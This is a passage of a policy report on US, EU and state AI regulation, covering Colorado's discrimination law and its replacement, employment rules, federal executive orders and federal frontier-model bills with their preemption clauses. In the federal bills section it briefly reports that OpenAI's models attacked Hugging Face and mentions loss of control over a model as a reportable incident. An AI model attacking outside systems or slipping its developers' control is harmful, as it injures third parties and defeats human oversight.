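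- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- notify the Attorney General and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had.

A credible report from a deployer also started the 90-day reporting period. Deployers that discovered discrimination themselves had to report it to the Attorney General within 90 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment for each system.

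If the developer in the example had found the 0.6 ratio on 1 March, its notice could have been due by 30 May. But the act covered only unlawful impact, so a developer that believed its customers could justify the gap might have decided it had nothing to report.

A developer that never tested its system would have discovered little, but the act discouraged skipping tests by requiring the documents to describe how the developer had evaluated the system for bias. A developer that met all these requirements would also have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the Attorney General rebutted that presumption.

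### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Phil Weiser, the Attorney General who would have had to enforce the act, later pressed the legislature for a delay, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, the legislature moved the start of the duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

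Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the act would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's views on fairness. It also argued that the disclosure duties were compelled speech and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

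The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended effects while permitting some discrimination that promotes diversity (CNA, *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*). Its lawyers wrote that the act would require AI systems to adopt an ideology that "prioritizes preferred demographic characteristics over accurate and merit-based outputs" (Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI*).

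The claim that Colorado ordered companies to discriminate is hard to reconcile with the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which covers only unlawful treatment or impact. The department had a better argument about the act's exemption for systems that widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". No court has ruled on either argument.

On 27 April the court approved an agreement that temporarily stopped Weiser from enforcing the act. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later, and it passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. Polis signed it on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, including federal efforts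 to override state AI laws.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) confirms that the new act repeals and re-enacts the 2024 act's provisions. But most of the new act, including the repeal, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The 2024 act, including its 90-day notice requirement, therefore appears to have been formally in force since 30 June 2026.

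Nobody has been able to enforce the act. Weiser said he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The court order also bars him from ever pursuing violations that occur before the protected period ends, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). A developer that found discrimination in August and hid it would probably face no penalty under the act.

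### What applies in Colorado from January 2027

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of reasonable care, the notice to the Attorney General and the developer's public summary. It instead requires that information be given to the people a system affects. The bill covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

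| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Not required |
| Documents from developer to deployer | Uses, data, limits and bias testing | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review |
| Notice of discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days | None |
| Impact assessments | Every year | None |
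| Notice before a decision | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

A deployer must also tell rejected applicants how to correct inaccurate personal data. Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. He must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

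The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the department's extra work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one employee's time to check notices from employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across the state.

The department adopted its rules on 19 November. They extend the act to loan servicing and debt collection, and they require a company to give specific evidence if it refuses human review on the grounds that it is commercially unreasonable, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules become final 20 days after publication.

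The lawsuit could still delay enforcement. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, a deadline that would fall on 17 December. Weiser can't enforce the new act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The duty of care that xAI and the Justice Department attacked is gone, so xAI would presumably have to rely more on its objections to compelled disclosure.

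Neither businesses nor consumer groups got all they wanted. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked for at least twelve months to comply. Weiser's department answered that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature had removed important safety and testing requirements, and in October it joined two other groups to ask for stronger rules.

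### When these rules apply to a frontier developer

Most duties fall on whoever makes the decision about a person. In Colorado, a frontier developer has duties mainly when it designs, sells or markets its model for such decisions.

| Use | Who probably has duties under SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- |
| A landlord ranks tenants with a general chatbot, against its terms of use | The landlord |
| A software firm builds a tenant-ranking product on a frontier model without the model developer's knowledge | The software firm and the landlord |
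| A frontier developer contracts to supply its model for that product | The frontier developer, the software firm and the landlord |
| A frontier developer sells its own tool for ranking job applicants | The frontier developer and the employer |
| A frontier developer ranks its own job applicants in Colorado with AI | The frontier developer, as a deployer |

The act excludes a general chatbot only if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. In late 2025 OpenAI's policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions, such as hiring, "without human review". A policy like that might not qualify, because it permits such use when a person checks the result.

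A developer can also be liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, but only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. A court would divide the fault between the companies. The developer can't avoid its share by making customers promise to cover its losses, because the act voids such contract terms.

Federal law can also apply to a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software firm Workday in 2023 after employers that used its hiring tools turned him down more than a hundred times. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. A frontier developer that only supplied the underlying model would be harder to describe as an employer's agent.

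### The European Union's postponed duties

The systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk include those that help decide who gets a job, a place at a school, a loan or public benefits. The provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. The provider must also design the system so that a person can oversee it and override its results.

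Europe's reporting duty resembles the one Colorado abandoned. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of discrimination law, to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Colorado's 2024 act allowed 90 days.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, European job applicants must rely mainly on existing discrimination and data-protection laws.

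An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer keeps its separate duties for general-purpose models. In Colorado, the same employer would usually be only a deployer.

### Employment rules in Illinois, California and New York City

| Rule | Start | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
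| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly independent bias audit, published results and notice to candidates |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Employers and their agents | No discrimination through automated systems, and four years of records |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Employers | No AI use with a discriminatory effect, and notice to workers |
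| California privacy regulations | January 2027 for existing uses | Businesses that replace human decisions with software | Notice, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

Illinois also prohibits employers from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Its law resembles ordinary discrimination law, so an employer can comply without testing its tool, provided the tool does not cause discrimination.

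California's privacy regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Legal 500, human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A program whose score a manager weighs with other information could therefore fall under Colorado's act but not California's privacy regulations.

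New York City's law uses the ratio test directly. An independent auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each by the highest rate. The employer must publish the results but doesn't have to reach a ratio of 0.8. A rejected applicant could then use a published ratio of, for example, 0.6 in a lawsuit under another law.

Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. The others didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell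 an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had received two complaints in about two years. Its staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department was unlikely to receive many complaints, because a candidate who never receives a notice may not know that an employer used a tool.

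Colorado officials faced the same problem in defining material influence. Their October draft presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its score and the outcome matched it. The presumption would cover a manager who interviewed every candidate, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the public hearing wanted the rule to depend on whether the manager had relied on the score. That would be fairer to a manager who reached the same conclusion independently, but New York's experience suggests that many employers would then decide that the law didn't apply to them.

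### The federal reversal

Executive Order 14110 called for guidance on tenant screening and advertising, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development published in May 2024. When Trump revoked the order, he also ended its civil rights policy.

President Trump went further on 23 April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the order, employers who fear liability feel pressure to consider race in order to balance their workforces by race.

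The federal employment commission decided to close its remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Applicants can still sue employers under the 1991 statute, which remains in force, and states can still enforce their own laws. But an employer whose software produces a ratio of 0.6 now has little reason to fear a federal investigation unless there is evidence of intent. Applicants who sue have to find and pay for evidence that the commission could once have demanded.

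### Disclosures about "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers being factually accurate and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

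The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025. Agencies that buy a language model must ask the seller for:

- its acceptable use policy;
- documents describing the model, the system or its data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can also ask about the model's training, hidden instructions, content filters and bias test results. If the seller breaks the contract's terms on the principles and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

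These procurement terms apply to frontier developers more directly than Colorado's act does, because OpenAI or Anthropic would normally supply the language model itself.

The administration is asking for some of the same information that Colorado's 2024 act required, including how a developer tested for bias. But the budget office is concerned with slanted answers rather than the unequal decisions about people that concerned Colorado. A developer could show that its model answers political questions evenly without knowing whether an employer's version rejects too many older applicants.

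### Accuracy and fairness

Critics are right that accuracy and equal results can conflict. Suppose 20 percent of applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B would miss rent payments. In each group, a screening program flags 70 percent of the applicants who would miss payments, and 60 percent of all the applicants it flags would miss them. By these measures, it treats the groups equally.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
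| --- | --- | --- |
| Would miss payments | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 93 | About 187 |
| Share of reliable tenants wrongly flagged | 12 percent | 31 percent |

A reliable tenant in group B is more than twice as likely to lose a home because of a mistake than one in group A. The landlord could equalise the last row by using a stricter standard for group A, but then the program's flags would not be equally reliable for both groups. When the underlying rates differ, only a program that makes no mistakes can satisfy all these measures of fairness.

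Disparate-impact law, though, lets a landlord or employer defend an accurate and necessary test even if its results are unequal. The conflict also depends on the data measuring the right thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, but Black patients had lower costs than other patients who were equally ill. Correcting this would have made the program better at finding sick patients and raised the Black share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

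### Cost and information

The objection about small firms was partly valid for Colorado's 2024 act, which excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments but did not excuse small developers from their documentation duties. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, told CBS News that the act "actually ran some off", referring to technology companies, but gave no figures. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's officials had published no numerical analysis of what the new rules would cost. Without one, neither side can show whether the burden is reasonable.

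Supporters of these laws argue that existing civil rights law can't work without information about the system. An applicant must identify the practice that caused the harm, which is difficult if the employer never mentions that software ranked the applications. Colorado's new notices should help, because they must explain the software's role and how to learn its name and developer.

They won't give an applicant the selection rates for each group. If the program in the earlier example rejected a woman, she could learn that it had ranked her, but not that it passed 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men. She would have to sue and obtain the figures from the employer, or persuade the Attorney General to investigate. Under the 2024 act, a developer that discovered unlawful discrimination would have had to tell the Attorney General.

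## Federal bills and the effort to override state laws

Congress could pass a statute that preempts, or overrides, almost any state AI law, including California's SB 53 and Colorado's notice rules, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can specify in the statute which state laws it displaces. If it doesn't, a court can still set aside a state law when a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

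A preemption clause can work as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a safety incident. With a ceiling, seven days would be the deadline in every state. With a floor, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15 days. With no clause, a developer would face all three deadlines, though it could meet them by filing everything within 72 hours.

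An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, as Butler (2025) argued on behalf of the privacy group EPIC in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. A President can tell the Justice Department to sue states and direct agencies to attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them that choice. But a lawsuit needs an existing legal basis, such as the First Amendment.

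### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. States that kept enforcing their laws would have lost federal money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

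Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Commerce Department was to identify those laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that other agencies were to review their own grants. It also reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target child safety laws, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

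Colorado's Attorney General threatened to sue over the funding threat, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also raised objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The Justice Department's best-known case is against Colorado's discrimination law, which the legislature replaced before any court ruled. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement also wouldn't bind a judge. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the task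 force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling.

The administration had more success by writing to a state senator. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator and plans to bring the bill back.

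The pressure has worked less well in other states. After Trump's order, New York completed its frontier law in March 2026 and Illinois enacted one in July.

### Four federal proposals

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

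| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone training above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
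| Reports | Incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses | Safety framework, release reports and incidents | Safety framework, release reports, incidents and internal-use summaries | Safety plans, reports on new models and major incidents |
| Deadlines | 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm | 15 days for incidents; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for incidents; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for an evaluator to report an imminent risk |
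| Audits | None | Every six months | Yearly for large developers; assessments at least every six months for very large ones | Regular reviews by registered evaluators |
| Recipient | Commerce, which tells congressional leaders within 48 hours in the gravest cases | Federal and state regulators | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in; police for imminent risks | Commerce |
| Effect on state law | No preemption clause | Three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models | Permanent ban on new state duties in three areas | Overrides some state laws in the same three areas |

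Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the widest range of reports. A developer would have to report that a model could help people obtain a biological weapon they couldn't otherwise build, even if nobody had tried. The developer would also have to report a near miss if only luck or an outsider's action had prevented serious harm. The Commerce Department could subpoena records and witnesses. Officials could not use a company's report to regulate or punish the company, except for breaking the reporting law itself, but they could act on evidence they found independently. Congress made the same compromise in its 2022 law on cyberattacks.

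The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its four kinds of incident from California's law, but unlike that law, it counts the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. If it learned of its models' role on 21 July, its report would have been due on 24 July under the FRONTIER Act and 28 July under Moran's bill.

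The FRONTIER Act also goes further than SB 53 on frameworks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions. The largest companies would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgement is much more demanding than Illinois's audit of legal compliance, and there is no agreed method for weighing the benefits against the risk.

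The bill counts a developer as large if, over three years, its revenue exceeds $50 million and it spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier requires both at least $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would have to produce release and incident reports but not a safety framework, much as in California today.

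The penalties could be far larger than California's because both House bills count each day separately. A report filed 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under Moran's bill. In California it would probably count as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also let the government stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days and then a final one lasting 90. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge for an order. Either rule would constrain a directive like the one in June that made Anthropic suspend two models. But the FRONTIER Act's limit covers only orders based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave a different national security reason might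 avoid it.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a mostly favourable post from the Canary Institute, notes that the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no investigative powers and no appropriation, and that it drops the whistleblower protections in the June draft. An employee could lose their job for sending the department a confidential report. The subpoena power in Moran's bill would help with the lack of investigative powers, so the two bills would work better together than either would alone.

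Other proposals overlap with these four:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
- A Senate bill published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) would create an AI risk board at NIST. It defines frontier models by their performance at dangerous tasks instead of by compute.
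- A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Energy Department test models above 10²⁶ operations, sometimes with classified methods.
- A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

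None of the four main proposals has become law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) showed Moran's bill in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, with no co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act in the same committee in September. The rest of the Great American AI Act became smaller bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in the summer but had not reached the floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

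Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set minimum standards instead of maximum ones, so that more protective state laws would survive. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

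Like the DNA screening bills, these will lapse with this Congress if they don't pass by 3 January 2027, and committees will then have to start again. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The bills would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor.

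### What would happen to each state duty

| State rule | AI Incident Reporting Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety frameworks and release reports in California, New York and Illinois | Stay | Replaced | Replaced |
| Incident reports in the same states | Stay, alongside the federal report | Replaced | Replaced |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Stays | Replaced | Replaced |
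| SB 53's protection for whistleblowers | Stays | Probably stays | Probably stays |
| California's training-data summaries | Stay | Replaced | Probably stay |
| Discrimination laws that bind employers and landlords | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Colorado's rule that developers give customers documents about a system | Stays | At risk | Probably stays |

The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on how developers build models but not laws on how people use them. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that most state AI laws would have survived but that the three frontier laws might not have. Trahan's office also named California's training-data law and parts of its watermarking law as at risk. Colorado's documentation rule is also at risk because it makes developers describe their training data.

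The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, covering only state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly leaves states free to regulate employers, landlords and other deployers through civil rights and consumer-protection law. Colorado's notices to rejected applicants would therefore continue, as would a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, insofar as it rests on general law rather than SB 53.

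The clause has several drafting problems, though. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force isn't new. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute.

The ban also has no start date, so it would take effect when the President signed the bill, before some of the federal duties began. If he signed on 1 March 2027, developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal safety framework, and the department would have until 28 August 2027 to open its incident portal. In the meantime, California and New York could not enforce their own rules on safety frameworks or incident reporting.

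The ban on state incident reporting covers "an AI model" of any size, but the federal duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If someone stole the weights of a DNA-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have no federal duty to report the theft, and a state might not be able to create one.

*Congress moves at tech pace* also warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties on free-speech grounds, the preemption clause might remain, leaving neither federal nor state rules. A revised bill could prevent this with one sentence ending preemption if the duties were struck down.

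Even Moran's bill might affect the states a little. It provides that information submitted to the Commerce Department "may not be disclosed under any State or local law" that requires disclosure. This probably refers to public-records laws, but a developer could argue that it also excuses them from reporting the same facts to New York.

### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of a single standard argue that companies can't reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. The trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

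The patchwork is much smaller for frontier reporting, because only three states have such laws. They use nearly the same definitions, and a company can satisfy all three by following the strictest. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a better example of a conflict. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. His concern for small businesses also has little to do with frontier laws, because small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ operations.

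The case for federal expertise is more persuasive. Federal officials can compare a company's report with classified intelligence and run tests that a small state office like New York's DIGIT couldn't. An attack by a model also crosses state lines, and even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. But Congress would have to pay for this work. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, while the FRONTIER Act provides only for registration fees.

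Opponents of preemption reply that states have acted while Congress hasn't. The Commerce Department never finished its own reporting rule. Congress can also learn from the states' experiments. The FRONTIER Act, for example, takes its 72-hour deadline from New York and its audit from Illinois.

A weak federal ceiling on state rules would stop that process. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel that Keith covered. He attributed the three-year limit to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft, and the ban in the introduced bill would never expire.

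A floor answers much of this objection, but courts would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". That could be hard to judge, since a state might require faster reports but accept less detail, or demand audits from fewer companies. The bill could reduce these disputes by requiring laws to be compared duty by duty and naming an official to decide. Butler favours a federal law that matches the strongest state protections and leaves courts to resolve direct conflicts. Such a law would also be simpler for companies, if Congress could agree on it.

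### Who supports what

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. A company that already works with outside testers can meet an audit rule more easily than a new competitor. OpenAI also has an interest in a single federal regulator now that California is suing it, though it has also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

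Anthropic's draft provides for outside evaluators, incident reports and a government power to halt a model. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and only if it posed a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The June directive did not meet that test, so the draft would have protected Anthropic's business, although review by a judge would help other developers just as much.

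The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a compromise. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard". She partly withdraws that promise in her November outline. Her office quoted nine organisations praising the original bill, but not CCIA, which hasn't said whether it would accept a federal floor.

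State officials from both parties have mostly opposed broad preemption. This is unsurprising because they would lose power, but the opposition has held even among Republicans under pressure from a Republican White House. Among civil-society groups, EPIC wants strong federal rules that let states go further. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting and wants the government to be able to block catastrophically risky models.

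Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. The unresolved issue is whether federal law should override state laws. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.
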